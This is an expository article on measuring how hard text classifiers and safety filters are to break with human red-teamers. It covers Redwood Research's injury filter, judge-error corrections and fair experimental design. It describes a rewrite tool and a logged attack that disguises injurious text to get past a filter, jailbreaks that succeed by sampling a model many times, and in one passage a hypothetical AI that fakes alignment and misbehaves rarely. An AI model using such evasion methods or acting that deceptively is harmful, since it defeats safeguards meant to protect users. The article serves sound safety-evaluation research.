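# Measuring the adversarial robustness of text classifiers with human red-teamers

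## What is tested, and how people search for failures

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as offensive and inoffensive. Many classifiers serve as filters, blocking text in a forbidden category before it reaches readers. A filter's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep working when someone deliberately looks for text that will get past it. One way to measure this is to pay people, called red-teamers or searchers, to write and edit texts until the classifier gets one wrong.

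In 2026, developers of large language models run classifiers on users' requests and the models' answers to block help with weapons or computer intrusion, among other things. Websites use classifiers to screen comments and posts.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier of this sort gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which is roughly an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter rejects every text that scores above it. A harmful text that gets through is a false negative, and a harmless text that is rejected is a false positive. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but produces more false positives. A filter that rejects every text has no false negatives, but it also rejects every harmless text.

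An operator can set a lower threshold when false positives do less harm. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for machine-written stories and could use a threshold of about 0.002, because a story generator can try again after a rejection. At that setting, their classifiers rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences with little loss of quality: human raters preferred the filtered continuation in a little over 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. Blocking a quarter of the harmless posts on a forum would do more harm.

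Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled texts from the same source as the training data. This measures how well the classifier handles texts that nobody wrote to fool it. A red-teamer tries a text, looks at the result, and then tries texts similar to those the classifier seemed to handle worst. A classifier that errs on one text in a thousand still errs on an enormous number of possible texts, and the red-teamer needs to find only one of them.

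*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) found a large gap between a classifier's performance on its test set and its performance against people trying to fool it. The classifier, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, caught about 82% of the offensive comments in its test set, and about 85% of the comments it flagged were offensive. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was 83.4%. Crowdworkers then tried to get offensive messages past it. They could earn up to five points for doing so, with two tries for each point, and scored 4.56 on average.

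Training on more ordinary data did not close the gap. Dinan and colleagues trained another version of the classifier on offensive messages that workers had written without trying to fool a classifier. Its F1 score was 88.0% on new messages of that kind, but 13.7% on messages from the third round of attacks, which workers had written to fool other versions of the classifier.

### Why success needs a human judge

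Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns image recognition, where the attacker typically starts with a labeled picture and changes its pixels by amounts too small to see. Because these changes don't affect the correct label, the attack has worked if the classifier's answer changes, and a program can check this without human help.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) objected that a defence against small pixel changes may do nothing against a slightly rotated picture, or against an attacker who just tries many pictures. They proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle. These pictures had no labelled original to supply the correct answer, so human judges decided it, and an attack counted only if they agreed unanimously. A model could decline to answer on any adversarial picture,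 but to prevent it from winning by rejecting everything, the rules required it first to reach 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary pictures.

Text needs a human judge even when the edits are small, because changing one word can change the meaning, as in "the knife missed him" and "the knife hit him." In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) ran an automatic paraphrasing system on long trivia questions and found that only 3% of its outputs were valid paraphrases. A second program could in principle check whether an edited text is still harmful, but Daniel Ziegler, who led the story-filter project, pointed out that if another model could tell reliably, his team should have used that model as the classifier (interview published by Filan as *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*).

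When the text is unrestricted, an adversarial example is any text that someone writes or edits to make the classifier get it wrong, however much it differs from an original. It becomes a validated failure when independent labellers confirm that it is harmful under a written definition.

### People in the loop, 2019 to 2021

Borrowing a scheme from secure programming contests, Dinan and colleagues built a classifier, let people try to break it, retrained it on the messages that got through, and repeated the process. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, workers had to fool the original classifier as well as the newest one, but this explains very little of the fall, because fewer than 1% of messages got past the newest classifier but not the original.

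The attacks also became less explicit. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of those written without a classifier to beat contained profanity, but none of the first-round attacks did. The attackers relied instead on negation, figures of speech, and facts that a reader has to know. When Dinan and colleagues then let workers reply to a conversation rather than write a single message, the average score rose back to 2.89. One worker answered a stranger who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is rude only in context. Retraining had made the classifier more resistant to the kind of attack it was trained on, but a modest change in the rules undid some of that improvement. Retraining also made the classifier worse on ordinary text, lowering its F1 score on the Wikipedia comments from 83.3% to 78.0%.

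In these rounds, the worker alone decided whether a message counted as offensive. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) added a check by other people in *Adversarial NLI*. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model must decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Writers composed statements to mislead the model, and at least two other people had to confirm the correct answer before an error counted. In the first round, the model's answer differed from the writer's on 29.7% of examples, but verifiers confirmed an error on only 18.3%. In the second round, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so about half of the apparent errors were not confirmed.

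Nie and colleagues also reported the number of tries and the seconds that writers spent per verified error, and both rose as the model improved. They said that comparing rounds this way requires equally good writers and equally difficult passages in each round. Their third round did not meet this condition because it added news, fiction and other new genres. The verified error rate rose slightly to 8.6% in that round, although it fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone.

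Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the method into a public web platform that started with four tasks, including hate speech detection. They argued that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems that interact with people. They also reported a validated model error rate, which is the number of confirmed errors divided by the total number of examples people entered. For hate speech, where the attackers were trained analysts, the rate was 43.9% over four rounds. Kiela and colleagues warned against comparing this rate with those for the other tasks, which had different models and interfaces.

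Kiela and colleagues also discussed objections to the method. Searchers may focus on one weakness of the current model, while later models may again fail on the kinds of examples found in earlier rounds, so they recommended testing on every past round as well as the latest. The method is also expensive. An example in Adversarial NLI cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with roughly 50 cents in an older dataset collected without a model to beat. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models improved and more attempts failed.

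### The injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues noted that most earlier projects had chosen tasks so hard for the model that people could easily make it fail without help. Their story filter became hard to break after some training, and they built a tool to help people search for failures.

Ziegler and most of his co-authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They wanted a small-scale version of a high-stakes setting, where even one failure is unacceptable, and they chose a "catastrophe" that non-experts could recognise. The system receives three sentences of a story and must add one more that does not introduce an injury. One language model, trained further on an archive of fan fiction, writes candidate sentences. The target classifier, a language model with 304 million parameters (adjustable numerical weights), scores each candidate together with the three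 sentences before it and must reject any that introduces an injury.

Labellers counted a continuation as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have thought. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as injuries.

Injuries are rare in randomly chosen continuations, so the team used simple rules to find more of them for the first training set. For example, the word "sliced" near "sword" suggested an injury if the text didn't mention bread. The team trained the baseline classifier on the resulting 166,210 labelled texts, about 10% of which included an injury, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds.

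In the manual round, contractors wrote a story opening and a continuation from scratch in a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a text if the score was below 0.05 and they believed that the text contained an injury. Partway through, the team switched to a classifier trained on some of the submissions, to make later ones more varied. This round added 1,492 training texts, but labellers judged only 46% of them injurious, which suggests that contractors often overestimated their success.

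In the paraphrase round, the language model GPT-3 rewrote the manual examples with other names and details, and the team kept only the versions that the classifier accepted. Human labellers then reviewed these versions, which takes far less time than inventing examples. The round yielded 12,514 texts for training, 21% of which were injurious.

In the last round, contractors used the new tool to produce 4,904 training texts, 62% of them injurious. According to Redwood Research's blog post about the project, searchers now started from a text that contained an injury and had to disguise it, instead of writing from scratch. Clicking on any word opened a menu of replacements that a separate language model had generated as plausible in that spot, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The tool highlighted in yellow the words with the most influence on the score. It calculated this influence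 from the gradient, which measures how sharply the score responds to a slight change in the numbers that represent a word. Searchers could also insert suggested words or type freely, and the score updated as they worked, as it had in the manual round.

Wallace and colleagues had already used highlighting and a live display, in an interface that showed trivia enthusiasts a question-answering program's current guesses and the words that led to them. In their worked example, the program recognises Brahms from the title of his variations on a theme by Haydn, and the question's author restores the German title to prevent this. Redwood added the ranked menu of substitutions.

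Ziegler and colleagues published the log of one attack on the classifier trained on the manual examples. The starting text, about a man who expects to search through more than a hundred bodies for a survivor, scored 0.67. Within eight minutes, the attacker had changed the man's binoculars to a rifle and made a few other substitutions, which lowered the score to 0.27. Further suggestions lowered it to 0.066, but a clause the attacker typed by hand raised it to 0.11. After 23 minutes the score was 0.002, just under that classifier's threshold of 0.0021. The text now described the man tearing around a maze among "mummified rotting bodies", hoping to meet a wanderer who had smuggled people towards a border. A labeller would have to judge whether that sentence still introduces an injury, because the score can't be used to determine this.

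### Two measurements

The simpler way to test the finished filter is to sample. The tester draws story openings at random, lets the generator continue them, has people label the results and counts the injurious sentences that the classifier accepts. The resulting failure rate applies only to that source of text. Redwood's team, for example, had accidentally trained the generator on only the first files of an alphabetical list, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider, with the particular kinds of injury that spies suffer, were heavily overrepresented.

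The other measurement is the average time a searcher needs to make the classifier fail, calculated as total search time divided by the number of validated failures. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) made the same kind of calculation for a question-answering model. People working alone found 21 successful attacks in just under nine hours, or about one every 26 minutes.

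A classifier can improve on search time or failure rate without improving on the other. Redwood's three rounds of training roughly doubled the search time, but the classifiers before and after those rounds each missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in a random sample. The failure rate is relevant to accidents in ordinary use, and the search time to deliberate attacks. In his conversation with Filan, Ziegler loosely matched these measures to two ways an AI system that only pretended to share its developers' aims might do harm. It could wait for an unusual input that showed training was over, which a searcher's strange texts roughly imitate. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testing would probably miss it but it would still happen in wide deployment.

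## Fixing the question and what counts as a failure

An experiment in which people attack a classifier with and without a tool can show whether the tool helps, whether the classifier has become harder to break, and how much effort a break takes. Each of these questions requires a different measurement.

Ziegler and colleagues timed their contractors against two classifiers, the baseline and the one trained on texts from all three rounds of attack. Contractors attacked each classifier with the rewriting tool and without it. On average, a successful attack took this many minutes:

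| Target classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 13 |
| After three rounds of attack and retraining | 44 | 26 |

In each row, the unassisted time divided by the assisted time gives the tool's speedup, which was about 1.5 for the baseline classifier (20/13) and 1.7 for the retrained one (44/26). In each column, the retrained classifier's time divided by the baseline's gives the robustness gain, which was 2.0 with the tool (26/13) and 2.2 without it (44/20). Each cell gives the effort needed for a break, such as 26 minutes against the retrained classifier with the tool.

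Dividing 44 by 13 gives 3.4, but this ratio combines the effects of the tool and the training. A team would make this mistake if it tested its old classifier with the tool and its new one without it.

A ratio doesn't measure absolute effort. The robustness gain is 2 whether the time to find a break rises from one second to two or from one month to two. An operator who wants to know whether a filter will hold up against someone with a free evening needs the time in minutes. But a ratio depends less on who did the searching, because skilled people are faster both with and without a tool, and some of the effect of their skill cancels out. That doesn't happen with an absolute time, so 26 minutes may be far too long an estimate for a better attacker.

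Whether a tool helps also depends on the unit of output. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, some with an assistant program that suggested questions. Unassisted workers who were not trying to fool a model took a median of 57.2 seconds per question, and 0.63% of their questions were valid ones that a question-answering model got wrong. When the assistant offered its most probable questions first, the median fell to 37.5 seconds. The error rate barely changed, at 0.62%, and the time per validated error fell from 11,537 seconds to 8,708, a speedup of only 1.3 times.

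Another version of the assistant first offered the questions that the model had answered worst. Workers saved almost no time per question, taking 55.6 seconds, but the error rate rose to 4.02%. The time per validated error fell to 1,760 seconds, a speedup of 6.6. This version was by far the better of the two when measured by validated errors per hour, although it would have seemed nearly useless if measured by questions per hour.

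### What the number is meant to estimate

Two experiments can both report a "success rate" and still measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, which looks at research on jailbreaking, or getting a language model to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is normally the share of attack goals achieved, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. An attacker may make many attempts at each goal.

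Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a distinction from statistics between an estimate, which is the number an experiment produces, and an estimand, which is the real-world quantity that number is supposed to approximate. In their example, a medical trial finds that 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the old one are alive after three years. It would be invalid to compare two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, and enrolling more patients would only make the wrong comparison more precise.

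They ask researchers to define the estimand by specifying a threat model with three parts. The success criterion defines which outcomes count as a successful attack. The goal distribution describes what attackers might be trying to achieve, and the experiment samples goals from it. The conditions cover everything else that affects the attack, including the attacker's information, resources and permitted methods.

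When red-teamers were timed attacking the injury classifier with the tool, an attack succeeded if the text introduced an injury but scored below the classifier's threshold. They had to disguise injurious sentences that the story generator had written after randomly chosen openings. They could see the live score, use the menu of substitutions, and rewrite both the opening and the continuation.

Changing any of these parts changes what is being estimated. The limit was 0.05 for texts collected for training, but the later timing experiments used each classifier's own threshold, about 0.002. A text that scored 0.01 would have counted as a success during training collection and a failure in the timing experiments, so comparing the contractors' speed in the two makes no sense.

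Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that a difference between the estimands would support the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. Measurement validity requires that the experiment measures those estimands. These requirements apply only when the goal is measurement. A red-teamer who is looking for examples of failure so that a developer can fix them doesn't need an estimand, because one example is enough to prove that a failure exists.

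### Best of 392 against one attempt

Their main example of incoherence is a comparison that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Huang's team tested two ways of jailbreaking a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They reported a 31% success rate for an existing method, which appends a string of characters to the request and refines that string over 500 steps. They reported 89% for their own method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words.

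For the existing method, they generated one answer per request, using the final string. For their own, they generated 392 answers per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that letting the judge choose instead makes only a modest difference. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while the 31% is the share for which a single answer succeeds.

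If each answer has an independent probability p of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in 392 is

1 − (1 − p)^392

At p = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so a request that fails 99 times out of 100 will almost certainly count as a success. Even at p = 0.001, the result is about 0.32, slightly higher than the rate reported for the existing method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would give the existing method credit if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

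They also reran part of the experiment to test whether the settings mattered. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose considerably as the settings made the model's word choice more random.

Both results are possible because an average success rate of 20% can arise in different ways. If one request in five always succeeds and the others never do, 20% of requests succeed whether each is tried once or 49 times. If every request instead succeeds a fifth of the time, a single try of each still gives 20%, but after 49 tries almost 100% have succeeded at least once. Random settings moved the model towards the second case by giving a small chance of success to many requests that previously had none, so that repeated tries were almost certain to succeed at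 least once.

Repeating a request can work nearly as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to a smaller version of Llama 2, with sampling set to be very random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new method that gets many attempts should at least beat repetition.

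Time per validated failure is less vulnerable to this problem because the total includes the time spent on every failed attempt, even if a searcher tries 392 variations. The problem returns if a report gives the share of sessions in which someone broke the classifier. If breaks arrive at random, once every 26 minutes on average, then with the same classifier and searchers, about 32% of ten-minute sessions will contain at least one break, compared with 90% of one-hour sessions.

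The goals can differ as well as the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 requests, which came from 16 categories of supposedly forbidden content, were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven. Yet in the original comparison, a success rate above 80% in this category was taken as evidence that OpenAI's models were breaking the company's own rules.

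Starting texts can also skew a classifier test. A description of a stabbing is harder to disguise than a passing reference to an old wound, so a group of red-teamers given more texts about stabbings will look slower, whatever tool they use.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with matching estimands, two scores can differ because the judge makes more mistakes in one experiment than in the other. The judge here may be a person, a program or a language model. Let α be the true share of attempts that meet the success criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the score that the experiment should produce on average:

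expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

They apply this to two systems that are equally easy to attack, with α = 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, but the first system scores 0.46 and the second 0.60. These figures determine the error rates. On the first system, the judge must recognise 76% of the real successes and wrongly accept 16% of the failures:

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

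On the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly accepts 30%:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A reader who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the second system was less safe. Learning that the judge was equally accurate on both systems would make the reader more confident in that conclusion.

The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A judge's errors can also depend on the attack. Attacks that append gibberish may cause a model to give confused answers, which some common judges mistake for compliance.

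A tool for human searchers could have a similar effect, because its substitutions tend to produce strange prose, like the sentence about "mummified rotting bodies" in Redwood's log. If labellers are more likely to see an injury in strange prose than in ordinary prose, they will confirm too many of the assisted searchers' texts, and the measured speedup from the tool will be too high, but it will be too low if the strangeness makes them miss real injuries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, which here means separately for assisted and unassisted texts.

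If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct the score by solving the equation for α:

α = (observed success rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the two systems above, it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 0.5.

Researchers have to estimate the error rates by having people check some of the judge's decisions, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include it. Suppose that the judge scores n attempts and that people have checked its decisions on m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures. If p is the observed success rate, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

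[p(1 − p)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose a judge counts 60% of 500 attempts as successes, and its measured TPR is 90% and FPR is 30% in checks on 100 real successes and 100 real failures. The uncorrected success rate is 60%, plus or minus 4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The corrected estimate is 50%, plus or minus 11 points. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the checks, so scoring thousands more attempts would not remove it. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable in small samples.

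The correction becomes unreliable when the judge can barely distinguish successes from failures. It divides by TPR − FPR, so when that difference is close to zero, small errors in the estimated rates produce large changes in the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the minimum condition that TPR must exceed FPR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that checking a judge on one model and reusing the results for another assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both. That assumption is false in the example of the two equally vulnerable systems. Applying the first system's error rates to the second system's score would give (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 0.73, instead of 0.5.

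A judge that misses most successful attacks makes a system look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true figure might be between 29% and 56%. This range is rough because the correction depends on the share of individual defects the judge catches, and the one-fifth figure is the share of kinds. The correction cannot help with the study's main batch, where the judge reported no defects, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero.

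### Writing the criterion and checking the labels

All of these calculations assume a correct answer for each attempt, which has to come from a written criterion. That criterion must be useful as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" is a perfectly precise but useless definition of unsafe behaviour.

The definition of injury that Ziegler's team used shows how much detail a failure criterion needs. Because the continuation itself had to add or worsen an injury, a searcher could not put a murder in the opening, follow it with a harmless sentence and claim a success. Using the most natural reading excluded far-fetched interpretations in which almost any sentence might conceal an injury. The injury also had to start by the end of the continuation, so threats that had not yet hurt anyone did not count. The team also sent everyone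 a document of examples and borderline cases.

Searchers still found borderline cases. In one, a man named John says that if he wounds his target, he will send a text message about the weather, in case someone is reading their messages. The continuation is that message, which predicts snow. A reader of the whole story knows that John has wounded someone, but the continuation itself doesn't mention violence. Under the written definition, this reasonably counts as a success for the searcher, but an operator who only wanted to keep graphic violence out of the stories would not count it.

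The team checked its labellers as well as its definition. Before starting, each labeller had to label ten texts and match the answers Redwood's staff had chosen. Staff later audited a sample of the labellers' work. Labellers did not know where a text came from, so knowing that it was an attack could not make them stricter. More than 100 people took part, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

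One label was usually enough for the training data, where 89% of the texts had only one. The test data required more care because a wrong label would directly change the result. Two people labelled each test text independently, and a third, more trusted person decided when they disagreed. If each person had an independent 10% chance of wrongly seeing an injury in a harmless text, this procedure would reduce that error rate to about 2.8%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because an ambiguous sentence is likely to mislead several readers in the same way.

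The two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary texts and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Attackers were looking for texts near the edge of the definition, where the classifier was weakest, and people also had trouble labelling those texts. The gap is partly due to how few of the ordinary texts, only 2.4%, contained an injury. Two people who answered "no" to nearly everything would have agreed on nearly all of them.

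A statistic called kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Assuming each labeller answered "yes" about as often as "yes" appears in the final labels, kappa was roughly 0.9 for the ordinary texts and 0.6 for the adversarial ones. Agreement was still worse on the adversarial texts, but the difference is less dramatic than 0.39% against 10.2%. Bartolo and colleagues, who had three people check every question in their experiment, reported a kappa of 0.46.

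The 10.2% is also somewhat doubtful. It corresponds to 351 disagreements, which implies about 3,440 texts, but Ziegler and colleagues list only 1,584 in their adversarial test set and do not explain the difference. If all 351 disagreements came from those 1,584 texts, the rate would be 22%.

A mistake made the adversarial labels less strict than the team had intended. Labellers of the training data could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labellers left the "unsure" option off the ordinary test texts. The team then removed it from the adversarial test texts too, to keep the test labels consistent. Many borderline texts therefore received a "yes" and counted as failures of the classifier, although the searchers had been told that the correct label should still "clearly" be a yes.

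Lenient labels could affect the robustness gain as well as the absolute times. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that contractors produced more borderline texts against the more robust classifiers. Suppose, for illustration, that a stricter rule would have rejected a tenth of the successes against the baseline and a third of those against the retrained classifier. The assisted times would rise from 13 minutes to 14.4 and from 26 minutes to 39, and the robustness gain would rise from 2.0 to 2.7. On those assumptions, the lenient labels would have made the training look less effective than it was.

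### From submissions to validated failures

Searchers decide when to submit a text, so a count of submissions includes texts they wrongly judged to be failures. Suppose that assisted searchers submit six texts an hour and unassisted searchers submit three, a raw speedup of 2.0. If independent labellers confirm 80% of the assisted texts and 95% of the unassisted ones, that leaves 4.8 validated failures an hour with the tool and 2.85 without it, and the speedup falls to about 1.7.

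The tool in this example encourages people to submit texts that have lost their harmful meaning. This is a risk when a program ranks substitutions by how far they lower the score, because the quickest way to lower the score of a violent sentence is often to make it less violent. But validation can also favour a tool. In Redwood's training rounds, labellers found injuries in 62% of the tool-assisted texts and 46% of the manual ones. If assisted searchers had submitted twice as many texts per hour as manual searchers, validation at those rates would have raised the speedup from 2.0 to 2.7.

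It helps to report both the share of attempts that red-teamers claimed as successes and the share that others confirmed. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), in which people tried to ask questions about pictures that a model would answer wrongly, lists both rates, along with the number of tries and the time per validated success. A large difference between the rates may mean that red-teamers misunderstood the criterion for success, that the rewards encouraged careless submissions, or that the criterion was vague.

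Validation must also stay equally strict when the classifier changes. Bartolo and colleagues found a validated error rate of 1.86% when workers tried to fool the model without an assistant, whereas earlier work with a different model had found 8.8%. They thought the newer model was more robust and their checks on the examples were tighter. Either would lower the rate, and we cannot tell from the two figures alone how much each contributed.

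### Grading how bad the failures are

A yes-or-no label gives the same weight to an obvious killing and a vague hint that someone was once hurt. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also rated texts for "egregiousness", which combined how severe the injury was with how likely it was that the text described one. One researcher rated ten tool-assisted texts for each of four classifiers, on a scale from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity). The researcher did not know which classifier each text had been written to fool.

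The ratings were somewhat lower for classifiers with more adversarial training. The highest-rated text in the baseline's sample reveals that a character has only one hand left. In the retrained classifier's sample, the highest-rated text has a character jump off a cliff and wake in the afterlife. The jump doesn't count because it is in the opening. The injury in the continuation is her father's death, which is implied when she sees him in the afterlife.

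Hiding the classifier's identity kept the researcher from deliberately favouring the retrained classifier, but the evidence is still weak. There was only one rater, so we can't tell how closely another person would have agreed, and the published error bars reflect only the choice of texts. Samples of ten are also small. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two group averages would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points, enough to hide a real improvement or suggest one that didn't exist.

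Combining severity and likelihood in one number is also a problem because a certain bruise and a possible death might both receive a 5, and a filter's operator might care much more about one than the other. Separate ratings would preserve the difference, and having several people rate independently would show whether they disagree more about severity or likelihood.

A team that rates every validated failure could also calculate the time per severe failure. Suppose searchers spend 260 minutes on each of two classifiers. They find 20 validated failures in the original, eight of them severe (rated 7 or higher), and ten in the improved version, two of them severe. The time per validated failure doubles from 13 minutes to 26, while the time per severe failure rises from 32.5 minutes to 130, a robustness gain of 4. The larger figure may be closer to what the operator wants to know, but it is based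 on only two severe failures of the improved classifier, and one more would reduce the gain to 2.7. The result would also depend on who was searching, since Redwood's researchers used the same tool to find more severe failures than the contractors did.

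## Setting up a fair comparison of assisted and unassisted searchers

To measure what a tool adds, an experimenter compares searchers who have it with searchers who don't, and tries to keep everything else the same, including the people, the starting texts, the classifier, the pay and how time is measured. A difference in any of these can change the result as much as the tool does.

### What the unassisted searcher keeps

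Redwood's rewriting tool combined an injurious starting text, a live score, highlighting and a ranked menu of replacements. An experimenter could remove some or all of these for unassisted searchers. If they keep the starting text and the live score, the comparison measures the value of the highlighting and the menu. If they have to write from scratch, as contractors did in the manual round, it also measures the value of the starting text. Removing the live score would probably increase the measured speedup further, because searchers would have to guess how close each draft came to the threshold.

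What the unassisted searchers are given should depend on what the team wants to decide. To find out whether the menu was worth building, a team that already has a rewriting page should remove only the menu. To measure how much faster its own red-teamers are than outside attackers, a team should give the unassisted searchers what outsiders have, which may be only a message that the filter has blocked a text.

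Feedback, instructions and bonuses can matter more than a tool. In their experiment on question writing, Bartolo and colleagues compared two groups of workers who had no assistant. One group simply wrote questions. The other saw the question-answering model's answers as they worked, had instructions to beat it, and earned a bonus for each validated error. The second group took 4,863 seconds per validated error, compared with 11,537 for the first, so the three conditions together made workers 2.4 times as fast. If only assisted workers had received them, the speedup would have looked like an effect of the assistant.

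Searchers may also have their own software, since anyone can now paste a story into a chatbot and ask it to make an injury harder to notice. An experiment that lets unassisted searchers do this compares the tool with what people already have, while one that forbids it compares the tool with people working without AI. The experimenter should write the rule down, because the boundary isn't obvious. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial in which programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. For the tasks without AI, they banned autocomplete that used a language model but allowed search engines, although some search engines use AI too. They also had the programmers record their screens, and found three instances of cheating in 54 recordings.

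The assisted arm should include every text for which the tool was available, even if the searcher didn't use it. The programmers did not have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, and in 16.4% of the recorded cases they didn't, so the trial measured the effect of having AI available. Redwood's searchers could likewise ignore the menu and type. Dropping the texts on which they did so could make the tool look worse than it was, because people may turn to the menu only when a text is difficult, and the assisted arm would then contain mostly difficult texts.

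### Who works with the tool

Some attackers write programs to help them and others don't, so data on assisted and unassisted attacks sometimes exist without an experiment. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of logs from Crucible, a public platform where people try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated any part of the attack, and 47.6% of the time when they worked entirely by hand. But the median automated solution took 11.6 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for the median manual solution.

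Neither comparison shows how automation would affect a given person's results, because users chose their own method. Mulla and colleagues point out that someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes is unlikely to write a program for it. The quick solutions are therefore mostly manual, and people use automation mostly on harder challenges. People who write programs may also be more skilled or more determined, which would raise their success rate even if the programs didn't help.

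The counting rules also favoured automation. Of the 347 cases that counted as automated, 187 also included manual sessions. A user who tried by hand, failed, and then succeeded with a program added a success to the automated side but no failure to the manual side.

The logs did not record which method a user had chosen, so the researchers inferred it. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual. They used these labels to train a program that helped sort the remaining sessions, relying most on the number of requests. Language models then examined the sessions that seemed likely to be automated. Under the starting rule, an automated session that succeeded on its fifth request would be labelled manual. Quick successes therefore tended to be labelled manual whichever method produced them, which may explain part of the difference in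 solution times.

Random assignment avoids these problems because chance, rather than the searcher, decides who gets the tool. Bartolo's team randomly assigned 1,931 crowdworkers to 20 versions of their task. With nearly 100 people per version, differences in skill should largely average out. Everyone saw passages from the same collection in nearly the same interface, but the assisted versions added a button that generated a question. The task was question answering. The design would work equally well for hiding injuries in stories, though the size of the speedup may not be the same.

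Only 1,559 of the workers contributed to the final data. Bartolo and colleagues removed the examples of anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time, and applied other quality checks. Removing people after assignment can undo some of the benefit of randomising. If having an assistant led careless workers to submit bad questions, the rule would remove them from the assisted group while similar people stayed in the unassisted one. A table of exclusions for each arm would show whether this had happened.

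With only a dozen red-teamers, random assignment can't be relied on to balance skill between the assisted and unassisted arms. Suppose that six of them need 10 minutes per success, the other six need 30, and the tool has no effect. If the team randomly puts six people in each arm and everyone works the same number of hours, there is a 57% chance that one arm will get at least four of the fast searchers. With exactly four, that arm would average 12.9 minutes per success and the other 18. The tool would then appear to speed people up by a factor of 1.4 if the assisted arm had the four fast searchers, or to slow them down by the same factor if the unassisted arm did.

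When every searcher works in both arms, fast and slow searchers contribute equally to each, so this problem disappears. But what searchers do in one arm can affect how they perform in the other.

### Learning, order and practice

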